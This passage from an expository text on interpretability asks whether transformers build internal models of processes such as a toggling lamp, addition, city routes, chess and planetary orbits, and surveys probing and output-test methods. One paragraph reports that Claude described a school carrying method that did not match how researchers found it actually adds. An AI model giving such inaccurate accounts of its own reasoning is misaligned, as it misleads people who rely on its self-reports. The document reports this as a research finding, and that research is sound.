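The answers in a table also have to come from somewhere. Somebody could fill the 20-step table by putting a real lamp through every sequence, which would take about 243 days at one step per second. For conversations, McDermott argues that filling the table by hand would defeat its purpose. If an actor answered the judge directly, nobody would credit the machine that transmits the messages with the conversation. A large team of actors could instead prepare answers to every message the judge might send next, and the machine would play back the matching one. The actors could work two messages ahead, then three, until they had recorded the whole table before the judge arrived. At every stage the judge would still be talking to the actors, but with a longer delay.

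Block compared his machine to a two-way radio, which also passes on somebody else's intelligence. But he thought it important that, with his machine, no signal from the judge ever reaches the people who thought of the replies. McDermott doesn't think this matters.

McDermott then describes how to fill the table without actors. If a program could model a person's mind, an automatic procedure could convert it into a table that gives the same replies for an hour. He calls this table an "optimized" version of the program and argues that anyone who attributes mental states to the program should attribute them to the table too. The equivalent for the lamp is to run the toggle on all million sequences and record its answers.

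The objection about filling shows that, barring an extraordinary coincidence, whoever made the table must have had access to the process or a model of it. But it doesn't follow that the finished table contains a model, because the engineer can throw the toggle away once the recording is complete.

Whether the machine has anything like the toggle's state depends on how it uses the table. Block describes a variant that stores conversations as a branching tree and moves down one branch at each remark. A tree for the lamp would branch at every step, with one branch for a press and one for a pause. Suppose somebody moves the machine's current position at step 2 from a "lit" point to a "dark" point at the same level. A press at step 3 then gives "lit", just as it would if somebody had forced the real lamp off. So this machine has a state, although it has about two million possible values where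 two would do. A machine that looks up the whole history at each step has no such position to change. The tree still stores the effect of a press separately at every branching point, so changing the effect at one point changes it for only one history.

### Combining the inputs before applying them

An ordinary transformer has too few layers to work like the toggle over a long sequence. Its input may be thousands of tokens long, but it may have as few as six layers, so it could follow only six steps if each layer carried out one change of the lamp's state. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that shallow transformers can nevertheless simulate any process with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

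The method treats each input as a function that turns one state into another. A press is the function "swap", which turns off into on and on into off. A pause is the function "keep", which leaves the state alone. Two functions in a row make another function, and the simulator can work it out without knowing what state the lamp is in. Take the inputs press, pause, press, press:

1. Combine steps 1 and 2. A swap followed by a keep is a swap.
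2. At the same time, combine steps 3 and 4. A swap followed by a swap is a keep.
3. Combine the two results. A swap followed by a keep is a swap.
4. Apply this to the starting state, off. The lamp is on, as it should be after three presses.

Four inputs took two rounds of combining, because each round halves the number of functions that remain. A hundred inputs take seven rounds and a thousand take ten. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer needs a number of layers proportional to log T for a sequence of length T. The width of its layers only has to grow with the number of states, at most as the square of that number.

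This computation uses the lamp's rules, since "swap" is what a press does. It can also handle interventions without a new row for each case. Forcing the lamp off is the function "always off", which combines with the others in the same way. If the inputs are press, force off, press and pause, the first two combine to "always off" and the last two combine to "swap". Together they make "always on".

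But the simulator never uses the lamp's state at step 3 to work out its state at step 4. As with the counter, overwriting the simulator's answer for step 3 does not change its answer for step 4, so the shortcut fails the strict test for representing the process's rule of change. It still represents what each input does to the state, which the counter's sum does not do explicitly and a table of whole histories does not do at all. Someone who looks only for a carried state would miss this representation.

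### Shortcuts whose depth doesn't depend on length

For many processes, a transformer can produce the right outputs with a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. The lamp needs only one layer, which implements the counter from the earlier example. The attention step can average all the inputs to compute the number of presses, and the rest of the layer converts this count into "odd" or "even".

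Liu and colleagues extend the idea using a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, which breaks finite-state processes down into simple parts, much as whole numbers can be factored into primes. For a large class of processes, called solvable, the only parts needed are counters that start again after reaching a certain number and memory cells that an input can reset. One transformer layer can simulate either kind of part, and the number of parts in a chain depends on the number of states but not on the length of the sequence. However, the layer width guaranteed to be enough grows at least exponentially with the number of states.

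Other processes probably have no shortcut of fixed depth and reasonable width. The smallest example has 60 states, which correspond to half the possible rearrangements of five objects. Liu and colleagues show that a fixed-depth shortcut for such a process would imply that two classes of circuits, TC0 and NC1, are equally powerful, which computer scientists doubt but have not disproved.

Some shortcuts depend on the details of the process. For example, suppose a robot moves along a line of cells with a wall at each end, and a move into a wall has no effect. Adding up all its left and right moves can give the wrong position, because the walls block some of them. The right method is to find the last time the robot was at a wall and add up only the moves since then. Liu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can do this for a line of any length.

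### Which solutions training finds

A proof that a shortcut exists doesn't show that training will produce one. Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers with between 1 and 16 layers on 19 processes, using random input sequences of length 100. Each network had to output the state after every step. Training covered at most a million of the more than 10^30 possible sequences, so a network couldn't have memorized the answers to the new test sequences.

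For every process, there was some depth at which the best of 20 training runs got more than 99 percent of the states right. The typical run was often much worse.

| Process | Layers | Best of 20 runs | Median run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 2 | 99.8% | 83.0% |
| Lamp | 12 | 100% | 86.4% |
| Three separate lamps | 10 | 100% | 59.0% |
| Robot on a line of nine cells | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Order of five objects as somebody rearranges them | 8 | 51.8% | 37.6% |
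| Order of five objects as somebody rearranges them | 16 | 99.9% | 99.1% |

The results are good evidence that training can find accurate solutions with far fewer layers than steps, but weaker evidence about which solutions it finds. Liu and colleagues found attention patterns in networks trained on the robot that agree with their proof. Some add up moves evenly, and others pick out the most recent visit to a wall. But they don't claim that the networks implement the constructions in the proofs, and accuracy alone can't distinguish a counter from pairwise combination. Researchers have since changed the activations of trained networks to identify which method the networks use.

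### Unusual counts and longer sequences

The counter contains a small lookup table, because a standard transformer has to learn separately whether each count is odd or even, unless its design includes a repeating function such as a sine wave. For 100 steps, this table needs 101 entries, while a table of every possible sequence would need about 10^30. The transformer has to learn the entries from training data, which includes few examples of unusual counts.

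Liu and colleagues tested this by training transformers on 40-step sequences in which each step had a 50 percent chance of being a press. Almost all such sequences contain between 10 and 30 presses, and fewer than one in ten million has 36 or more. When the researchers tested the models on sequences with a 5 to 95 percent chance of a press, accuracy fell sharply as the chance moved away from 50 percent. Accuracy also fell as the number of presses moved away from the usual range, as one would expect of a counter with missing entries.

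The transformers did worse with unusually few presses than with unusually many. Liu and colleagues suggest that the networks had linked the count to the position in the sequence. A count of three was common in training, but mostly near the beginning of a sequence, whereas in the test it could also occur at step 40. Randomly shifting the position labels during training considerably improved performance on low counts.

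The transformer's accuracy also dropped steeply on sequences longer than those used in training, and shifting the position labels helped but didn't solve the problem. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network that updates a stored set of numbers at each step, remained perfectly accurate in all these tests. It also did better when the training data gave the correct state at only a few steps. On the task of rearranging five objects, the transformer's accuracy then fell considerably, while the LSTM's did not.

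Transformers can avoid these failures if they write down the state after each input and read it back before the next. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to do this and biased their attention towards recent tokens, because otherwise a network could use the same shortcut as before without using what it had written. With both changes, the transformers remained accurate at unusual counts and greater lengths. The written text carried the state that the network itself lacked, but the transformers had to do the steps one at a time.

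### Arithmetic by combining heuristics

The lamp gives heuristics little to work with. If each step has an even chance of being a press, somebody who misses just one step can do no better than guess whether the lamp is lit. Addition is different, because partial information about the numbers narrows down the answer. If one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, the sum ends in 5, whatever the other digits are. If both are close to 50, the sum is close to 100. (Heuristics can do well on the lamp if the inputs are lopsided. When each step has only a 1 percent chance of being a press, answering "dark" every time is right 91 percent of the time after ten steps.)

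*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". It records which problems activate individual neurons and which answers each neuron makes more likely, then labels each neuron with the rule it appears to follow. One neuron is labelled as responding to results between 4 and 6 and to a particular pattern of digits. The ten answers it promotes most include "5", "05" and "005", but also 948 and 891, which fit neither label. Such labels can be useful summaries of what a neuron does without being complete. If a network relies on such neurons, no single one has to be right about every problem, because the correct answer only needs more total support than any other.

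In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds two-digit numbers. They trained a replacement model, a more readable network that copies the outputs of parts of the original. Its units, called features, often correspond to recognizable properties of the input. To find out what a feature does when the model adds, they recorded its activity on all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99.

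For 36 + 59, they found two pathways that work in parallel:

- One estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other works out the last digit exactly. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The estimate is 92, and the nearest number ending in 5 is 95, the right answer. Numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so the right one is closest whenever the estimate is off by less than five. An estimate of 89 would be closer to 85, so a network that relied only on these pathways should sometimes be wrong by exactly ten.

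Dividing the problem this way also makes the stored tables much smaller. A complete table for two-digit addition has 10,000 entries, while a table of last digits has only 100. Lindsey and colleagues describe the features that combine last digits as a lookup table, like the one children memorize for single-digit sums.

When researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The pathways they found contain no carrying step. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from written explanations in its training data, separately from learning to do it. A system's explanation of its method is itself an output, so it can match how people explain addition even when the system adds differently.

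### Testing whether the parts are reused

Some parts of a bag of heuristics are quite general, not just memorized answers. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9, for example, is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. It is active in a table of astronomical measurements, at the point where an observation that began at minute 6 should end 38 or 39 minutes later, and in academic citations, where the year of publication depends on the volume number and the year the journal began.

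Lindsey and colleagues used one of these citations to check that the feature affects the output. The model originally predicted 1995 as the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When they replaced the features for adding a 6 and a 9 with features for adding two 9s, its prediction changed to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9 = 18. Suppressing the original features without replacing them also changed the answer. So the model uses this part of its arithmetic for more than one kind of question.

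The last-digit pathway is right for every pair of last digits, so it resembles an internal model of one part of addition more than a rule of thumb. The pathway for size is approximate, and neither pathway represents carrying as people do it on paper. Whether Claude has a model of addition therefore depends on whether the process being simulated is the function that gives the sum or the written procedure for finding it. Researchers have also found many local rules in networks trained on the board game Othello, which raises similar questions.

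Lindsey and colleagues found that their diagrams gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those explanations left out most of what the model does. The swapped digits are better evidence than the diagram alone, because the researchers swapped them in Claude itself.

### The clock and the pizza

Adding last digits is modular addition, in which numbers start again at zero when they reach a limit. The limit is 10 for last digits, 12 for hours and 2 for the lamp. A network can store the answers in a table, but it can also compute them geometrically. Liu and colleagues cite 2022 work by Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum, who examined a transformer trained on addition modulo 113 and concluded that it had learned to represent numbers with sine waves. This amounts to placing the numbers around a circle.

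The "clock" algorithm adds angles. On a 12-hour dial, each hour is 30 degrees, so 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270. They add up to 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock, and 5 + 9 is indeed 2 modulo 12. A network that stores the points as coordinates can get the coordinates of the answer from standard identities:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

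These require it to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other.

The "pizza" algorithm begins by averaging the coordinates of the two numbers, which gives their midpoint. For 5 and 9, the midpoint is in the direction of 7 o'clock. For 0 and 2, which have the same sum modulo 12, it is in the opposite direction, 1 o'clock, so both midpoints are on the same line through the centre. Every pair with this sum has its midpoint on that line, and every other sum has its own line. The network can therefore get the sum from the line alone, using absolute values to ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on.

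The pizza algorithm has a weakness that the clock lacks. The numbers 4 and 10 also add up to 2, but they are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. Nearly opposite pairs have a midpoint close to the centre, which gives only a weak signal. A network can compensate by using several circles with the numbers arranged differently on each.

In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported that networks trained to add two numbers can learn either the "clock" or the "pizza" algorithm. Networks with ordinary attention tended to use the clock, while those forced to give both numbers equal attention used the pizza. Both kinds can answer every problem correctly, and both represent the numbers in a circle, so finding the circle shows something about how a network represents its inputs but not how it adds them. One clue is how strongly the network prefers the right answer,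 which depends on the distance between the two numbers if it uses the pizza algorithm but not if it uses the clock.

### What training and limited capacity rule out

A network can't contain a table larger than its weights can store. A trillion weights of 16 bits each could hold a one-bit answer for every 43-step sequence of the lamp, but not for every 44-step sequence. Training imposes a tighter limit, because a network that only stored answers from its training data would have none for new sequences. If a network trained on a million sequences gives correct answers for new ones drawn from 10^30 possibilities, it must be using something that the sequences have in common.

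This argument rules out a single complete table, but not small tables within a larger computation. A 16-layer transformer could follow the lamp for 100 steps by handling ten inputs in each of ten layers. Each of those layers would need a table of the 1,024 possible ten-step sequences, and would pass the resulting state to the next. Such a network would combine lookup tables with a toggle. Language models can also use more than one mechanism to answer the same question. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, identified Texas and then Austin, and also used a more direct association between Dallas and Austin.

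Limited capacity doesn't always favour an internal model that works like the process, even though such a model is usually small. The toggle is smaller than any table, but how easily a network can implement a mechanism depends on the network's design as well as on the process. A transformer with only 16 layers can't update the lamp's state 100 times, one input after another, before giving its answer. Its limited depth rules out the step-by-step simulation, while counting takes a single layer.

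Training also does not penalize a mechanism for errors on inputs missing from the data. A network that has learned the lamp by counting may therefore be nearly perfect in training but fail when somebody presses the button at almost every step. More examples with unusual counts would probably correct those errors by filling in the missing entries, but the network would still be counting.

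## Tests on outputs alone

People who can't see inside a network can test it by choosing which histories to give it and which of its answers to compare. A common test gives a sequence model the beginning of a sequence and checks whether its most likely next token is one that the process allows. Vafa and colleagues show that a simulator can score well on this test without tracking the state of the process. In their example, two players take turns dropping disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A move is invalid only if its column is full. A simulator that picks a column at random makes a valid move in more than 99 percent of positions.

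Next-token predictions guarantee that every longer sequence is right only if they are exactly right. Two different states can allow the same moves for the next hundred steps before they differ, so a better test is to look for a continuation that is allowed from one state but not the other. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, such a continuation exists for any two distinct states.

### Compression and distinction

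The compression test takes two histories that leave the process in the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the network separates them by the right continuations. Both tests use the shortest continuations that are allowed after the first history but not after the second. Precision is the share of the network's distinguishing continuations that also distinguish the histories in the real process, and recall is the share of the real distinguishing continuations that the network reproduces. Recall doesn't apply to the compression test because no continuation distinguishes the two histories in the real process. Precision in that test is 1 if the network treats the histories alike and 0 otherwise.

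Suppose a network simulates the lamp by counting the presses and looking up the answer for that count. Its answers are right for counts up to 30, but higher counts were rare in training, and it says "dark" for all of them. If people press at random for 40 steps, it is right 99.97 percent of the time. Let a continuation be a reading of the lamp, either at once or after one more step. The network then gives these readings:

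| Continuation | After 21 presses (odd) | After 31 presses (odd) | After 20 presses (even) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read at once | lit | dark (wrong) | dark |
| Pause, then read | lit | dark (wrong) | dark |
| Press, then read | dark | dark | lit |

Comparing 21 presses with 31 is a compression test, since both leave the lamp lit. The network allows "lit" and "pause, lit" after 21 presses but not after 31, so its precision is 0. Comparing 31 presses with 20 is a distinction test. Three continuations are right after 31 presses and wrong after 20: "lit", "pause, lit" and "press, dark". The network makes only the last of these distinctions, so its recall is 1/3. Its precision is 1 because that distinction is real.

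The lamp also shows why a tester needs both tests. A simulator that always outputs "dark" passes every compression test, but its recall in the distinction test is 0. The counting network also passes the compression test when the tester compares 31 presses with 33, because it gives the same wrong output for both. The choice of histories also affects the score. If they come from people pressing at random for 40 steps, only about one pair in 1,500 includes a count above 30, and the network gets an almost perfect score.

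### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained to predict the next token in routes through Manhattan, using the start and end points of real taxi rides. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One training set contained only shortest routes, another contained the shortest routes on maps with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third contained random walks. The state of this process is the current intersection and the destination.

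The networks seemed to have learned the city. They produced valid routes for 96 to 99 percent of new pairs of origin and destination, and 97 percent of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths really were the shortest. But the new tests gave very different scores:

| Training routes | Valid next turns | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
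| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

To picture the errors, they reconstructed a street map from the routes that each network generated. The algorithm kept the real intersections and added a false street only when no real one fit the directions. Even for the random-walk network, the map contained streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. To test whether occasional errors in directions from a correct map could produce the same result, they also corrupted true routes at the network's own error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

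They then forced the networks to take detours by sometimes replacing a proposed turn with another legal one. With a 1 percent chance of a random detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest paths fell from 99 to 69 percent. With a 10 percent chance, it fell to 8 percent. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, and roughly a third of routes of that length would meet a detour at the 1 percent rate, so most routes that met a detour seem to have failed.

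The random-walk network did far better. It still produced 97 percent valid routes when the chance of a random detour was 50 percent, and 74 percent when it was 75 percent. The same network failed half its compression tests, but a single difference is enough to fail a pair. A language model gives every token some probability, so the tests count a token as allowed only if its probability is above a threshold, here 1 percent. If a network gives a turn 1.1 percent after one history and 0.9 percent after another, the pair can fail, even though that turn would rarely appear in a route. A compression score of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean that half the map is missing.

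Some networks do well on these tests. Vafa and colleagues examined two networks trained on the board game Othello, one on championship games and one on synthetic games. The two scored about equally on older measures, but only the network trained on synthetic games did well on compression and distinction. It also played nearly perfect games despite detours, while the other failed immediately.

Large language models from 2024 and earlier did worse on puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed the whole arrangement, but its compression precision was 0.21, meaning that when two sets of statements left the same arrangements possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about what could follow.

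### Training that favours a consistent state

The taxi results depend partly on how the networks were trained. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) used the same random walks but trained for six passes instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first. They also trained the network to make its next activations predictable from its current activations and the next token. This rewards it for summarizing the past in a form that a fixed rule can update, which ordinary training does not require.

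When two histories led to the same state, an ordinary transformer treated them alike in 65 percent of cases, and the modified one did so in 71 percent. When each turn had a 75 percent chance of a detour, the modification raised the share of valid routes from 85 to 95 percent. The map reconstructed from the modified transformer still had false streets, but they were sparser and mostly local.

A third network, trained to predict several tokens ahead, also produced valid routes 95 percent of the time under detours, yet its compression score was only 64 percent. Better navigation therefore doesn't require better compression. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several tokens ahead does improve compression, so the effect on compression may depend on details of the training or the measure.

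### An opponent that looks for errors

A tester can search for histories that make the network fail, rather than sampling histories. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, did this with 24 transformers trained on chess games. Their program plays White and, at each turn, picks the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. The network then plays its most probable reply, so the test needs no probability threshold.

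Networks trained on the larger sets of games chose legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 percent of the time on ordinary test games. The search still found illegal moves from all 24 networks. It was much more effective than the adversarial detours from the taxi experiment, which replace a network's move with the legal move it gave the lowest probability. In chess, those detours were about as effective as random moves.

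One network trained on 16 million human games looked fairly robust, since the search succeeded in just under 40 percent of games that began with openings from its training data. The success rate rose to 67 percent after 20 random legal moves and 86 percent after 60. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the network had seemed reliable because its moves kept leading games towards familiar positions. Many of the networks also became unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in training. A position's legal moves don't depend on how long the game took to reach it, so this failure resembles that of the lamp counter on unfamiliar counts.

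### Teaching the network a new task

A network might have a good model of a process but use it poorly for the task it was trained on. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore look at how a network learns something new. They call their method an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't read activations as other probes do. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extrapolate in one way rather than another when the examples allow several. The method has four steps:

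1. Choose the states that the network is supposed to represent.
2. Make many small datasets, each of which assigns a random answer, 0 or 1, to every state. Histories that lead to the same state always get the same answer.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means training it a little further.
4. Compare the copies' answers for new histories. Two histories with the same state should get the same answer from each copy, and histories with different states should often get different answers.

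For the lamp, a tester might fine-tune a network to output "red" after 3 or 5 presses and "blue" after 4 or 6. A network that extrapolates from the lamp's state will output "red" after 7. One that has learned only the number of presses might output "blue", because 7 is closer to 6 than to 5. Both answers are consistent with the examples, so this tests how the network tends to generalize rather than whether it has made a mistake.

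On a line with five positions, all the networks had learned to make only legal moves. The transformer scored 0.48 for agreement within a state, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, and 0.68 for separating different states. An LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same measures. On Othello, a transformer whose preferred moves were legal 99.9 percent of the time scored 0.70 for agreement and 0.62 for separation. An untrained transformer, fine-tuned on the same small datasets, scored 0.71 and 0.84.

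But the Othello network had learned something about the board from its original training. When Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained it further to predict which player had more pieces, it was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for a network that started untrained. So a network can score low on the probe and still have learned useful information about the state. One possible reason for the low score is that a transformer's activations also contain details of how the game reached a position, and training on a small dataset with random answers may lead it to use those details.

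When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the Othello board, it often drew a wrong board that had exactly the right set of legal moves. The transformer was also less likely to distinguish two boards if they allowed the same moves. It seems to have learned a coarser representation of the board that was enough for its original task.

### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

The best-known use of this method concerns gravity. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force

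F = G × m_1 × m_2 / r²

where m_1 and m_2 are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that learns to predict orbits also makes the step from Kepler to Newton. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, meaning that they accounted for almost all the variation in the planets' positions. A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of that from assuming that the planets stay where they are.

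The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer on small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. It also predicted forces poorly after they fine-tuned it on 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system.

In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits the data, was applied to the network's force predictions to find the law they implied. Five samples of the predictions gave five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m_1)), and none was Newton's. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples of a comparison set, where predictions were made from the true states by copying the forces of the two most similar training cases.

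Their conclusion that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample goes further than the evidence, because all five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one pool of test orbits. The search can only combine a few operations, such as sines, cosines and multiplication, and it returns some formula even when the predictions follow no simple law, so the changing formulas may only show that the search is unstable in such cases. The comparison with the true states still shows that this network's predictions don't follow Newton's law.

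Part of the task was also impossible to learn from the original training data. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit when the sun is far heavier, and the simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another. A model could therefore predict the orbits perfectly without containing any information about the planets' masses, which the force depends on. To reduce this problem, the researchers included two true force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, so that each noticeably moves the other. The results were still poor, and the search returned F ∝ m_1 / exp(r).

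### Replies to the orbit experiment

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure came from the way the network received its data. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, so the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the best weighted sum of a token's learned numbers recovered its coordinate with an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents positions this imprecisely can't accurately calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

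They instead gave their transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to past positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up later. These changes made it more accurate than the best versions with bins, but still didn't favour Newton's description. When the transformer was given 100 past positions, linear probes of its activations recovered the size and shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with about 0.9. When it was given only the last two, the R² for the force rose to 0.999 and that for the ellipse fell to about 0.9. They describe the first network as Keplerian and the second as Newtonian, and the Keplerian one predicted the orbits better.

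This experiment shows that a modest change in architecture can alter what a network represents, but it is weaker evidence that the network discovered a law. With equal, short time steps, physics gives approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

An accurate prediction from two positions therefore almost determines the acceleration, and the force on a planet of fixed mass is proportional to that acceleration. Since all the planets in this experiment orbited the same sun, the results also can't show whether the network has learned how force depends on mass. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in unfamiliar situations, but their evidence comes from probes, not from teaching it new tasks.

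A network with more physics built in gave a clearer success. Vafa, Chang and colleagues recount that Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravity in 2023 from a network trained on orbital data. The network's design already included Newton's laws of motion, so it had to learn only how the force depends on the bodies.

### From test results to an internal model

A network that fails one of these tests isn't producing the tested outputs from an accurate model alone, but it may still contain such a model and use it only for some tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues also gave three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions in an orbit and a few values of the force, without saying what the values represented. The models mostly filled in the missing values badly. Their training data included a lot of physics, so the failure is better evidence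 that they didn't apply Newton's law here than that they had no representation of it.

A failure on a test that involves fine-tuning is also open to doubt, because the extra training may have caused it. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) notes that researchers still have a poor understanding of how fine-tuned networks behave.

How much a success proves depends on which alternatives would have failed. Suppose a tester thinks a network is equally likely to track the lamp's state or to be the counter that says "dark" for every count above 30. A thousand right answers after random 40-step histories raise the probability that it tracks the state only from 50 to 57 percent, because the counter would probably get them all right too. One right answer after 31 presses rules out the counter. So success under a change that training didn't prepare the network for is much better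 evidence than a long record of ordinary successes.

Even so, output tests can't distinguish two algorithms that compute the same function on every allowed input, such as the toggle and an exact counter. Kepler's and Newton's methods agree about a single planet orbiting a fixed sun, however many orbits the tester checks. Their predictions would differ if a second sun were added, because the orbits would no longer be ellipses, but the tester would have to think of this case and the network would have to be able to accept it as input.

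Fine-tuning is a partial exception, because it changes the weights, and networks with the same outputs may change differently. On the line with five positions, the LSTM and the transformer both made only legal moves but extrapolated differently when they learned new tasks. This suggests that they differ internally, but the difference could be in how easily training alters each architecture rather than in the algorithm each had learned.

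## Reading the process's state from a network's activations

No test of outputs can tell a toggle from an exact counter, so researchers also look at what a network computes on the way to its answer. Their usual tool is the probe. For the lamp, the procedure would be:

1. Choose a quantity with a known right value for every input, such as whether the lamp is lit after ten steps.
2. Run the network on many inputs and record its activations at one layer.
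3. Fit a simple function from the activations to the right values, leaving the network's own weights alone. A linear probe uses only weighted sums of the activations, while a non-linear probe is usually a tiny neural network with one hidden layer.
4. Score the probe on inputs that played no part in the fitting.

A high score shows that the state can be read from the activations, but the network may neither have computed the state nor rely on it.

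### When the input already contains the state

Suppose a network receives the angle of a swinging pendulum ten times a second and predicts the next reading. The pendulum's state consists of its angle and its speed, but the network receives only the angle. If a linear probe recovers the speed from the activations, that would not by itself show that the network has discovered it. Ten times the difference between the last two angles is a good estimate of the speed, so the same probe would do about as well on the raw readings.

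This worry is a general one because, by Takens's theorem, a long enough window of past readings generally contains the whole state. Five readings are enough for the pendulum. However, the theorem allows the window to encode the state nonlinearly. If a linear probe fails on the raw window but succeeds on the activations, the network has at least made the state linearly readable.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg raise the same doubt about text. Word co-occurrence counts already contain a rough linear record of facts such as which city is the capital of which country. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found linear representations of places and dates in the activations of language models. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it would take more work to show that the models learned these representations, because the linear structure may already have been in the data.

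### When the probe does the computing

Suppose a network's activations after ten steps are just a copy of the ten inputs, with 1 for a press and 0 for a pause. The network hasn't computed whether the lamp is lit. The best possible linear probe predicts "lit" for five or more presses and is right on only 62 percent of the 1,024 sequences. But a non-linear probe with ten hidden units can be right on all of them by adding up the presses and outputting 1 for odd totals and 0 for even ones. The probe itself then computes the lamp's state, so its perfect score is no evidence that the network does.

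A probe can also memorize. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, a language network. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech, choosing among 45 tags. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. These random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's scores on the real and random tags its selectivity.

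| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task but became far better at memorizing. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a similar probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0 percent) than on the real one (92.3 percent).

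*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects to this control task. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so the best strategy there is to memorize each word's tag. In the lamp example, if every ten-step sequence got a random label, the probe with ten hidden units couldn't memorize all 1,024 labels, because it has only 121 adjustable numbers. It would look highly selective even though it does all the computing itself. A better check in this case is to fit the same probe to the raw inputs, or to the activations of an untrained network with random weights. If it does equally well there, training has added nothing that the probe needs.

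The right control therefore depends on what else the probe might be reading. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states will succeed when researchers patch them into a language model. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by reading only the position. To test for this, the study trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes did better than the controls. Their AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, was higher by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

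None of these controls shows that the network uses the state. The idle bit attached to the lamp's table would pass them all, so researchers also have to change the activations.

### A network trained on Othello moves

The best-studied example is a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 tiles, starting with four discs in the centre. A legal move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so its current colour depends on later moves elsewhere on the board.

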